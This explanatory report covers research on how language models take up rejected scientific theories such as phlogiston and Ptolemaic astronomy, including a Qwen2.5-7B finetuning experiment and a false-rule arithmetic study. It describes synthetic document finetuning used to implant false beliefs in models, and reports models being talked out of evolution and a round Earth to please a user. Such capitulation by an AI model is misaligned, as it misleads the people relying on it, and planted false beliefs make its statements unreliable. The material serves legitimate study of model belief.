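# What language models learn from coherent but rejected scientific theories

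## What a scientific framework is and how a model's belief in one is tested

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, which is also the source of most of what it later states as fact. When researchers train a finished model further on documents that all take some false claim for granted, the model often begins to answer as though the claim were true.

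Most of these experiments concern single claims, such as a wrong oven temperature for baking cakes. A rejected scientific theory is a framework, a set of connected claims and explanatory habits that together account for a domain. Earth-centred astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning, for example, each gave connected answers to a whole field of questions, and able scientists worked within them for generations. How a model takes up a framework matters in practice because AI developers also use written documents to give models a general outlook and a set of values.

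### The phlogiston theory

Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. It held that everything combustible contains a substance, phlogiston, which escapes into the air during burning. Charcoal leaves little behind, so charcoal must be nearly all phlogiston. Rusting is a slower escape of the same substance. *Phlogiston Theory*, a page of university teaching notes, puts the chemistry of metals in two lines:

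metal → metal calx + phlogiston

metal calx + charcoal → metal + ash

Roasting a metal leaves a powder called calx, which modern chemists call an oxide. In phlogiston theory, heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal, which explains smelting. The theory also says that animals breathe out phlogiston and that a closed volume of air can hold only so much of it. A candle under a glass jar therefore goes out for the same reason that a mouse under the jar suffocates.

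Phlogiston theory has trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they burn. Burning about 24 g of magnesium leaves about 40 g of white oxide. If the metal was calx (the oxide) plus phlogiston, then 24 = 40 + p, where p is the weight of the phlogiston in grams, so the phlogiston weighed minus 16 g. In modern chemistry, the extra 16 g is oxygen from the air.

Anyone who accepts phlogiston therefore has to explain why the metal gains mass, and eighteenth-century chemists offered several explanations. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, recounts that a few considered whether phlogiston had negative weight, while others conceded that something from the air enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves. Henry Cavendish gave the neatest explanation in 1784, when he took oxygen to be water deprived of its phlogiston. On that view, the metal's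 phlogiston (p) joins the oxygen (16 g) to make water, the water joins what is left of the metal, and the total is (24 − p) + (16 + p) = 40 g, whatever phlogiston weighs. Cavendish judged that phlogiston explained the phenomena at least as well as Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory. Chang thinks this was reasonable at the time, since Lavoisier was wrong about acids and relied on an unobservable fluid of heat. The phlogiston theory also made successful predictions. In 1783, Joseph Priestley expected that a calx heated in "inflammable air" (hydrogen) would turn back into metal, and lead calx did.

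Some false facts stand more or less alone. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted in a model the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Someone who accepts this has to change very little else. The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web in which some strands hold up many others and some hang at the edge. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use this picture to separate how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it turned out to be false. Phlogiston was central, because a chemist who dropped it needed new answers about air, metals, mass and breathing. *Elements and Atoms*, a history of chemistry, notes that Lavoisier's explanation of combustion extended to respiration.

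### How a model learns a claim from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model starts with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. At every position in the training text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which has no term for truth. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. For example, the weights that best predict a collection of phlogiston treatises are the ones that predict phlogiston chemistry.

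Finetuning repeats the calculation after pretraining on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to finetune a model by training far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the model computes with W + BA. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has about 67 million numbers; at rank 64, B and A together have about one million. The model uses the added matrices for every prompt, whether it is about chemistry or golf, and nothing in the arithmetic confines their effect to the subject of the training text.

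Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses this machinery to implant a chosen claim. Slocum and colleagues started with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers) and ideas for each type, and wrote, criticised and revised the documents. The team put a short tag in front of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without these steps the trained model brought up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. They finetuned with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The universe context also specifies details that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether the length of the year changes if gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The makers of a phlogiston corpus would similarly have to choose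 an answer to the weight problem, or leave it out on purpose and test for it later.

Mechanistic editing uses no training documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes it as locating a single fact in the weights and overwriting it there. The editor supplies a subject, an old object and a new object, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake", "350°F" and "450°F". To implant anything longer, Slocum and colleagues had to split each universe context into one-sentence claims and rewrite every claim in that form. "Metals are compounds" would fit the form, but the habit of explaining a dying flame by saturated air probably would not, because it is a way of reasoning about many cases and has no single object to replace.

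To learn more from documents than the sentences they contain, a model needs out-of-context reasoning, which is the ability to draw a conclusion from facts seen only in training and not in the prompt. Suppose one document states that charcoal is almost pure phlogiston and another that a calx becomes metal when it takes up phlogiston. A model that later recommends heating the calx with charcoal, though no document did, has combined the two statements. Sometimes the model must infer the belief itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports such an effect from training on reactions that imply a belief. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on untrained items was 23.3 points. It was 24.4 points after the researchers removed the items whose situations most resembled the training ones, so near-copies do not explain the effect.

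### Four possible outcomes

A model could be finetuned on thousands of phlogiston lectures and textbooks that cover fire and metals but not breathing. Compartmentalization would mean that the model uses the theory only where a topic, style or tag cues it and keeps its earlier belief elsewhere. Generalization would mean that it applies the theory to consequences that the training text left out, such as those for breathing. Leakage would mean that the training changes beliefs or behaviour that the theory does not bear on. Repetition would mean that the model does no more than reproduce trained statements when a question resembles them.

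Four questions help to tell these apart, with the first two in the style of the training text.

| Question | Answer is the same as before training | Answer has changed |
|---|---|---|
| What does tin lose when a chemist roasts it? (In the training text) | The training had no visible effect | Repetition, at least |
| Why does a mouse die sooner in a sealed jar where a candle has burned? (Breathing is not in the training text) | Repetition only | Generalization |
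| What does the flame in a modern gas boiler take from the air? | Compartmentalization, if the tin answer changed | The theory has spread beyond its historical setting |
| How many moons does Mars have? | No leakage on this point | Leakage |

The outcomes can occur together. A model might generalize only within a compartment, reasoning fluently about the mouse in phlogiston terms whenever a prompt sounds like 1770, but still using oxygen to reason about the boiler. Distinguishing generalization from leakage also takes some judgment. Phlogiston plainly bears on the weight of burnt magnesium. Whether it bears on the conservation of mass in general depends on which phlogiston theory the documents teach, since Cavendish's version is consistent with conservation, while a version that gives phlogiston negative weight is hard to reconcile with it.

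Historical theories are also harder to test with because pretraining text already contains histories of chemistry. A model that gives a good phlogiston answer about the mouse may be recalling it rather than inferring it. Astronomy has the same problem. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports that a pretrained model could already produce premodern astronomical language in response to some prompts. Invented science, such as inverse-cube gravity, largely avoids this problem.

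### Ways of measuring belief

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how far an implanted claim carries over to related tasks, holds up when challenged and is represented internally like real knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts their tests and adds one in which the model rates samples of its own behaviour.

The easiest test is to ask the model a direct question, either open-ended or multiple-choice. This test cannot distinguish belief from repetition, and a model playing a role will pass it. The wording of the question also affects the answer, so any single reply is a noisy measurement.

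Downstream tasks test whether a model uses a claim when it isn't asked about it directly. For the false cake temperature, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The equivalent for phlogiston might be a ventilation plan for a mine. These tasks expose a model that only repeats the claim, but a model that has merely received the claim in its prompt can also pass many of them and then abandon the claim under pressure. A model that fails may still hold the claim but lack the skill to see what follows from it.

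A challenge test pressures a model to abandon a claim. The researcher tells the model that its training contained something false and asks for an answer from first principles, or has a second model argue against it for several turns. A model that gives way may still have believed the claim. Sokol and colleagues talked several models out of claims as secure as evolution and the roundness of the Earth without offering evidence against them. In one approach, they got the model to agree that it and the user were partners who needed shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. Some newer models held out longer. If a model can abandon the round Earth to please a user, its abandoning phlogiston is weak evidence of what it believed beforehand, unless the test also includes true claims for comparison.

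Linear probes use a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected activations for simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. Their simplest probe uses the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average of the false ones. For a new statement with activations x, the probe computes σ(θ·x), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a score near 1 means the probe classifies the statement as true. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. The researchers could also make the model treat false statements as true by altering its activations, which is evidence that the model uses this information and does not merely contain it.

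It is less clear what the direction represents. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements in some early layers misclassify almost all statements containing "not", though this problem disappears in the middle layers. A more serious worry here is that a probe may detect likely text instead of true text, because finetuning on phlogiston is designed to make phlogiston sentences likely. In Marks and Tegmark's plain city statements, truth and the probability of the text correlated at 0.85, so a probe trained only on those could be detecting likelihood. They checked for this using negated statements, where the correlation was −0.63.

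The truth direction probably arises because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so distinguishing true from false helps a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this can happen in a small model. But phlogiston claims also appear alongside other phlogiston claims, so a coherent false theory might get a high probe score where an isolated false fact would not. A model's probe scores can also change with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a few turns of role-play could reverse the scores of statements on the conversation's topic, while the scores of general facts stayed roughly the same.

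### Playing a part, and the word "belief"

A chemistry teacher can explain smelting in terms of phlogiston without believing the theory. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined whether models can also say things without believing them. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 historical characters, among them Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and tested it on false claims that were accepted in the character's era. Their instructions for writing these claims included phlogiston, the aether and the miasma theory of disease as examples.

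The trained models answered in character 98.4% of the time, but their internal representations changed little. On a probe scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, finetuning raised the score of the era's beliefs by 0.05. When asked whether they were sure, the models defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time. They defended claims that were both true and accepted in the era 64.9% of the time, so they were able to stand by an answer when questioned. A heavier method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised the defence rate to about 62% and the probe score by 0.124. Models thus seem to hold a theory to varying degrees. The lighter training consisted of general conversation, including questions about memorable smells and whether people can change, so it shows how much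 of an era's science a model adopts along with a persona. Training on a corpus that argues for the science might have a larger effect.

Belief and role-play are hard to separate in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, so an attempt to change a model's belief may only make it play a role. Sutradhar and Roger count a model as believing a claim supplied in a prompt only if it acts on the claim and never cites the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. They concede that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to say that it believes something.

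Some researchers would not use the word "belief" for language models at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls them deflationists and their opponents inflationists, and defends a modest inflationism that allows talk of mental states where it carries few metaphysical commitments. According to interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder applied this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). In three settings, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, they questioned models about 500 cases in 16 different ways, inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much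 worse for weaker ones. This is decent support for using the word "belief" when it concerns one yes-or-no question, but it doesn't establish whether a model's beliefs fit together as a theory. Researchers in this field therefore use "belief" in a modest sense, to mean a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true, without implying consciousness.

There are few direct experiments on whole rejected theories, and the phlogiston-trained model above is imaginary. Slocum and colleagues say they studied isolated factual beliefs, not interconnected belief systems. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes finetuning on fabricated sums, which teaches a false rule but no scientific theory. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* comes much closer to a full framework. It reports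 finetuning a small model, and then the larger Qwen2.5-7B, on a corpus of Earth-centred astronomy.

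## Training on astronomy from before Copernicus

The astronomy experiment tested whether a language model trained only on authors who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could arrive at the idea of a moving Earth. A friend of the researcher had remarked that a language model probably could not have invented complex numbers, and old astronomy seemed a way to test the point. The models never made a coherent case for a moving Earth, but their output showed how training on the old books changes what a model writes.

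### The theory and the corpus

Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, held that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe and that everything in the sky circles it. Each planet now and then stops against the background of stars, moves backwards for a while and then goes forward again. Ptolemy explained this by having the planet move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a large one, the deferent. When the planet is on the inner side of the epicycle, its backward motion outweighs the forward motion of the deferent. Mercury and Venus never stray far from the Sun in the sky, so Ptolemy kept the centres of their epicycles in line with it. According to Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, so the Earth must be there.

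Copernicus published the heliocentric (Sun-centred) alternative to this geocentric (Earth-centred) astronomy in 1543.

The researcher collected English translations of ancient and medieval works, largely from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The collection included Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *Physics* and *On the Heavens*, and Sacrobosco's *On the Sphere*, the standard medieval astronomy textbook. Some works had much less to do with astronomy, such as Cicero's *Tusculan Disputations* and an early history of the Spanish voyages to America.

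The researcher then removed explicit references to heliocentrism, along with footnotes and translators' comments, because a Victorian translator of Ptolemy knew about heliocentrism and might mention it. This kind of contamination is common. For wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, another small model, the developer gathered 306 Project Gutenberg texts composed before 1543 and found later vocabulary in about a quarter of a sample. Nearly all of it came from nineteenth-century prefaces and editors' notes, and the cleaning did not remove all of it.

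Filtering of this kind may also change what a model learns from the corpus, because Ptolemy and Aristotle both argued against people who thought the Earth moved. If the filter removed those passages, the model was not trained on those arguments. Any passages the filter missed left the idea of a moving Earth in the training data.

### A small model trained from scratch

In the first phase, the researcher tried to filter modern astronomy out of a body of general text, mostly historical English, and trained a model with 110 million weights, Model A, on what remained. The researcher then trained Model A further on the astronomy corpus to produce Model B. If the corpus taught the theory, the theory should have appeared more often in Model B's output than in Model A's.

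Neither model could hold a conversation, so the researcher gave them openings to continue, such as "Of the celestial motions and the place of the Earth, one may begin thus". The researcher used 112 of these prompts, 28 in each of four groups: astronomy, declarative statements, questions and general topics. Each model continued each prompt 15 times, which gave 1,680 texts per model. Another language model labelled the texts, for example as geocentric, as mentioning a moving Earth or as ambiguous.

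Fifteen continuations of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so treating all 1,680 texts as independent would overstate the evidence. The researcher instead used a permutation test that works prompt by prompt. For prompt *i*, let aᵢ be the share of Model A's texts with a given label and bᵢ the share of Model B's. The test statistic is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over the 112 prompts. If the astronomy training made no difference, each prompt's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the researcher flipped the signs at random 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of these trials in which the average was at least as far from zero as the real one.

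After the training on Ptolemy and Aristotle, geocentric texts fell from 3.3% to 1.9% (p = 0.014) and mentions of a moving Earth fell from 8.3% to 5.7% (p = 0.023). With five labels tested, these p-values are not very strong evidence. The evidence is much stronger that ambiguous texts increased, from 41.0% to 54.8% (p < 0.0001). Model B also hedged more, with the share of texts containing a phrase like "it seems" or "according to" rising from 11.6% to 20.2%, probably because scholastic authors hedge a lot.

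So Model B had learned to write in a scholarly style, but its astronomy was no firmer. Its texts were also poor. The models occasionally wrote something like "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", but the sentences around it made little sense. A judge has little choice but to label a text that contradicts itself "ambiguous". Part of the rise may also have occurred only because Model B stayed on the subject of the heavens, since many of Model A's texts received none of the main labels.

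The form of the prompt mattered more than the training. Model A mentioned a moving Earth in 27.4% of its continuations for question prompts, 3.8% for astronomy prompts, and 2.1% for declarative prompts.

Size is the obvious explanation for the incoherence. The small model learned from about 30 million tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7 billion weights and a training collection of 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, about 1,800 times as much. wal.sh describes the same weakness in a model even smaller than Model B, which writes sentences with a convincing period rhythm but does not sustain an argument across a paragraph. It is hard to test which astronomy a model has learned if it cannot describe any astronomy consistently for a paragraph.

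### Adapting a model that already knew modern astronomy

For the second phase, the researcher used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights whose training data almost certainly included modern astronomy and histories of the older astronomy. This phase could no longer answer the original question, because Qwen could produce a heliocentric answer from memory. The researcher instead tested how training on the old texts would change what Qwen wrote.

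The researcher finetuned Qwen on the astronomy corpus and tested it after 500 and 1,000 training steps. The finetuning used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen original weights. Each version produced five continuations for each of the same 112 prompts as before, or 560 texts.

This time the judge labelled each text's explanatory frame and stance separately. The frame is the vocabulary and machinery in the text, such as celestial spheres or epicycles. The stance is the text's position, which could be geocentric, heliocentric or ambiguous. The two don't always match, and the judge labelled one continuation premodern in frame but heliocentric in stance. In it, the finetuned model attributed the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac to the Earth's motion, then discussed solstices and meridians in the manner of an old textbook.

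| | Before finetuning | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all texts** | | | |
| Premodern frame | 30.9% or 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric stance | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric stance | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| **Share of premodern texts only** | | | |
| Geocentric stance | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric stance | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Before finetuning, Qwen already wrote geocentric astronomy 8.2% of the time, with spheres turning around the Earth. Finetuning roughly doubled both this rate and how often the model used the premodern frame. Most of the change had happened by step 500.

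The researcher's explanation is that Qwen could already write like a medieval astronomer and that finetuning made it do so more often, without changing what it was likely to conclude once it was writing that way. The argument rests on splitting the geocentric texts by frame:

P(Geo) = P(Geo | Premodern) × P(Premodern) + P(Geo | Not premodern) × P(Not premodern)

Here P(Geo | Premodern) is the share of premodern texts that are geocentric. Texts outside the premodern frame were geocentric at most about 1% of the time, so the second product is small, which leaves

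P(Geo) ≈ P(Geo | Premodern) × P(Premodern)

If finetuning changed only how often Qwen used the premodern frame, the first factor would stay at its original 24.3% while the second rose to 65.4%. The predicted rate would then be 0.243 × 0.654 = 15.9%, which equals the observed rate.

The exact match is partly luck. With the share measured after finetuning, 23.5%, the product is 15.4%, and the remaining half a point comes from texts outside the frame. The calculation is less accurate within single groups of prompts. It predicts about 27% geocentric texts for declarative prompts, where the observed share was 21.4%, and about 13% for questions, where it was 14.3%. Gaps of this size are not surprising, since each group has only 140 texts per version.

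The paper gives two starting values for the premodern frame, 35.2% in one table and 30.9% in another. Only the lower one fits the rest of the numbers. If 35.2% of all texts were premodern and 24.3% of those were geocentric, geocentric premodern texts would make up 8.6% of all texts, more than the 8.2% total for geocentric texts. The average over the four groups of prompts is also 30.9%. The discrepancy does little harm to the argument, because even if the higher figure were right, the geocentric share of premodern texts could have been at most 23.3%, and the prediction would drop only to about 15.2%.

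### Whether the position changed within the old frame

A change of frame cannot explain how few heliocentric texts Qwen produced after finetuning. Before finetuning, 12.7% of its premodern texts were heliocentric. If that share had stayed the same as the premodern frame spread to 65.4% of all texts, at least 8.3% of all texts (0.127 × 0.654) would have been heliocentric, even if none outside that frame were. After 1,000 steps, the total across all frames was 2.7%.

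Before finetuning, about 42 of 173 premodern texts were geocentric and 22 were heliocentric (counts calculated from the reported percentages). Afterwards, about 86 of 366 were geocentric and only 8 were heliocentric. Among the premodern texts that took a side, the geocentric share rose from about two-thirds to more than nine-tenths. The researcher attributes the sharp fall in heliocentric texts mainly to a rise in ambiguous ones and concludes that the relation between frame and stance stayed largely unchanged, but this is true only for geocentrism.

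The researcher also cites texts in the modern frame, where the heliocentric share barely changed, from 68.7% to 66.7%, but hardly any such texts were left by then. If all the percentages use the same labels, about 15 of the 560 texts (2.7%) were heliocentric, and 8 of those were premodern. That would leave about 7 heliocentric texts in the modern frame, so the 66.7% would describe a group of about ten texts.

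Paired comparisons of the two versions on the same prompts show the same pattern. Of 560 pairs, 141 changed from a modern frame to a premodern one and only 9 changed in the opposite direction. Just 19 changed from heliocentric to geocentric and 2 did the reverse, whereas 100 lost a mention of the Earth's motion and 30 gained one. The researcher assessed these changes with McNemar's test, which measures whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would allow. Unlike the test in the first phase, it treats the five continuations of a prompt as independent. This hardly matters for the 141 against 9, but it could matter for the 19 against 2 if the 19 came from a handful of prompts.

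Finetuning mostly stopped Qwen from writing that the Earth moves, and less often led it to write that the Earth stands still. This is plausibly because an astronomer who takes a central Earth for granted has little reason to keep saying so while calculating the position of Mars, and the filter had removed explicit mentions of heliocentrism. A model that learns to predict such text should become less likely to mention heliocentrism without becoming much more likely to deny it. By contrast, each of Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents was written to support a chosen claim.

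The formula also cannot show whether the frame or the stance comes first, because the split is true by definition and works just as well the other way round. About nine in ten geocentric texts were premodern before finetuning, and nearly all were afterwards. The researcher suggests that Qwen in effect settles on a frame, which then limits the stance. Testing this would take an intervention, such as altering the model's activations to change the frame and checking whether the stance changes too.

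A change of frame may also involve a change in belief. Someone who explains the planets by nested spheres has adopted much of Ptolemaic astronomy, even if they never mention that the Earth is at rest. The researcher reran the analysis with stricter definitions, which required a premodern text to use concepts such as epicycles or crystalline spheres, not just an old-fashioned style. The share of premodern texts still rose from about 23% to 56%, so finetuning made Qwen use more of the old astronomy. About a third of the premodern texts were geocentric both before and after finetuning. The rest may be less neutral than the label "ambiguous" suggests.

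### The prompts and the judge

All of these results come from prompts in a premodern or scholastic style. The researcher wrote the prompts for the small models, which were trained mostly on older English texts, and reused them for Qwen to keep the two phases comparable. The prompts were a strong cue for what kind of text Qwen should produce.

Old-fashioned wording alone can affect a modern model's answers. Luo and colleagues used a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. They had another model rewrite the questions in the prose and setting of the period before 1800. On the rewritten questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a newer relative of the model in the astronomy experiment, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of their own model, trained on text up to 1913, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Old words in training data can also have a wide effect. In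 one experiment, training on old bird names led a model to act as if it were the nineteenth century.

The effect of the astronomy training varied a good deal between the four groups of prompts:

| Prompts | Premodern frame, before → after | Geocentric, before → after | Heliocentric, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 37.1% → 85.0% | 12.9% → 26.4% | 40.7% → 4.3% |
| Declarative | 44.3% → 79.2% | 15.0% → 21.4% | 6.4% → 2.9% |
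| Questions | 38.5% → 90.0% | 5.7% → 14.3% | 38.6% → 3.6% |
| General | 3.6% → 7.1% | 0.0% → 1.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Qwen's answers to the general prompts hardly changed, so there is little sign that the old astronomy spread into unrelated subjects. Before finetuning, Qwen gave a heliocentric answer to old-fashioned questions nearly 39% of the time, but it almost never did afterward. The wording of the prompts cannot explain this drop, because it was the same both times.

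The experiment did not include plain modern questions about the sky. If the finetuned Qwen still explained the seasons correctly to a schoolchild, its geocentric astronomy would be confined to prompts that sound medieval. If it used celestial spheres in that explanation, the training would have affected its answers much more broadly. The researcher states that the experiment studies behaviour within a historical style that the prompts had already activated.

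Text continuations are also weak evidence of what a model would tell a user in its own voice. A model that continues a passage is predicting what the passage's author would write next, and the author of a sentence about "wandering stars" probably believes that the Earth is at the center of the universe. Challenge tests and downstream tasks are harder to run on a model that only continues text, though a prompt could still be written as a modern almanac or a plan for a space probe.

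The judge was a single language model, and some of its labels look doubtful. In one continuation, the unmodified Qwen attributed the idea of a great sphere turning around the Earth to common people who knew of it only by hearsay, adding "for this is the popular opinion". The judge labelled this geocentric, although the passage reports the view without endorsing it. The judge labelled the continuation about the zodiac heliocentric. That text attributes the Sun's yearly path to the Earth's motion, but then describes only an Earth that spins on its axis, which could still be at the centre of the universe. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, but both involve the distinction that the stance label was supposed to draw.

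Machine judges have trouble with historical writing. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that finetuned models could imitate period prose well enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the imitations from real historical text. The astronomy researcher changed the definitions, which shows that the result does not depend on one wording of the instructions, but not that the judge read the passages correctly. Two historians of astronomy could check that at little cost by labeling a few hundred of the texts.

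### Old prose and old knowledge

A broader test of historical writing also suggests that finetuning on old text changes a model's style most easily. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built 866 questions from English texts published between 1831 and 1930 and measured which of several answers a model rated most probable. They too finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on period text. Its accuracy at filling gaps in period passages rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, while its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. The researchers note that the answers to the gap questions are long enough for style to determine their probability, so the first figure largely measures style. The questions don't focus on superseded theories, so the results may not hold for theories such as epicycles.

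Their results also show how much scores can depend on the method of testing. When they compared probabilities, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931 ranked first on the gap questions, with 39.5%. When the same model had to write the missing text itself, it passed 1.5% of them. The astronomy experiment used only written continuations. Comparing the probabilities that Qwen assigns to "the Earth moves" and "the Earth stands still" after the same opening would have added a measure that needs no judge.

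The labels in the astronomy experiment do not measure whether a text describes Ptolemy's theory correctly. One prompt was about why Mercury and Venus do not wander through the whole sky. Ptolemy explained this by keeping the centres of their epicycles in line with the Sun. The unmodified Qwen wrote that the sphere of Mercury revolves around the Moon, which sounds medieval but does not explain the planets' connection to the Sun. After 1,000 steps of training on a corpus that included the *Almagest*, Qwen continued a prompt about the planets' uneven speed by writing that something must be moving them, perhaps the Sun. The passage does not mention epicycles, the best-known part of Ptolemy's answer.

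These are single passages, and better ones may exist among the 560, but they suggest a more demanding test. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is, so it could never appear as a nearly full disc. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that it does. A model that had learned the framework, and not just its vocabulary, should be able to work out from Ptolemy's circles which phases of Venus are possible. Such questions would test generalization, which the experiment's two labels do not measure. They would need careful design, because Qwen's training data surely covers Galileo's discovery.

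The models that Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned to speak as historical characters did answer questions about consequences. They reasoned consistently from a false belief of the character's era in 34.5% of follow-up questions after lighter training and in 70.1% after heavier training. Here too, when challenged on an old belief, the lightly trained models often withdrew the claim but kept speaking in character.

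The heavier training also made the larger of the two models deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often, and it lowered the internal scores of truths that the character's era had rejected. The lighter training produced no comparable drop in those scores. Qwen's near-abandonment of heliocentrism could be an early stage of the same change, or Qwen could be imitating a medieval narrator who keeps to the subject. Running truth probes on the finetuned Qwen, using sentences about the Earth's motion in plain modern English, would help distinguish these explanations.

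## Whether training favours correct arithmetic over a consistent error

Qwen had learned modern astronomy long before it was finetuned on Ptolemy, so the astronomy experiment could not show which theory a model would favour if it were trained on both together and equally often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this kind of choice by training language models from scratch on school mathematics problems that each appeared with two solutions, one correct and one wrong. The models leaned towards the correct solutions when the mistakes were random, but this preference disappeared when the mistakes followed a single false rule.

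A false rule of algebra is far smaller than a scientific theory and explains nothing. But, as with phlogiston chemistry, anyone who applies it will get the same answer to the same question and related answers to related questions. The experiment tests the effect of that consistency alone.

### Random mistakes and a false rule

The main collections each had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. A program generated and checked them, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of a text. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x.

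| Solution | First step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 2x + 11 |
| False rule | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 | 2x + 5 |

The false rule here is a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term in the brackets. Someone who knows this rule can predict that the next problem, 4(x + 3), will come out as 4x + 3. The random error, 2x + 11, doesn't help them predict the next mistake.

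### Measuring the preference

Earlier versions of the paper relied on pairwise accuracy, the share of problems for which the model gives the full correct solution a higher probability than the full wrong one. The preference for truth looked large by this measure. Accuracy against random errors rose from 65.3% in a model with 3.5 million weights to 85.2% in one with 86 million, while accuracy against the false rule stayed between 43.5% and 51.0%.

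However, a model can do well in these comparisons without favouring correct answers. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and ten possible wrong ones, and half of the solutions in the training text are correct. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. It can't predict which mistake will occur, so it splits the other 50% evenly, giving each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong one, so pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

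The revised paper uses a measure that avoids this problem. It takes all the wrong answers that could have occurred, adds up their probabilities, and calculates the share that goes to the correct answer:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong₁₀)]

For a model that copies frequencies, the correct answer's share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. The false rule gives only one wrong answer, to which the same model would assign a probability of 50%, so the share is again 0.5. Krestnikov measured the share on the training problems, where this baseline is exact because each problem appeared once with each kind of solution. A model that had memorised the particular mistake made on each problem would also score 0.5.

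The model with 86 million weights gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. It therefore favoured correct answers over random errors by only about 1.4 to 1, a much weaker preference than a pairwise accuracy of 85.2% suggests. Krestnikov repeated the comparison with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights and found the same contrast. The effect is therefore not confined to tiny models, although even the largest was trained only on synthetic mathematics.

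Krestnikov has withdrawn some of the conclusions in the earlier versions. Those versions reported an experiment with several false rules, one of which was chosen at random for each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. This seemed to show that a second false rule was enough to restore the preference for truth, but a model that merely copied answer frequencies would produce the same jump. With two false rules, the correct answer appears 50% of the time and each wrong answer 25%, so the correct answer wins every pairwise comparison even though its share is the same as with one false rule.

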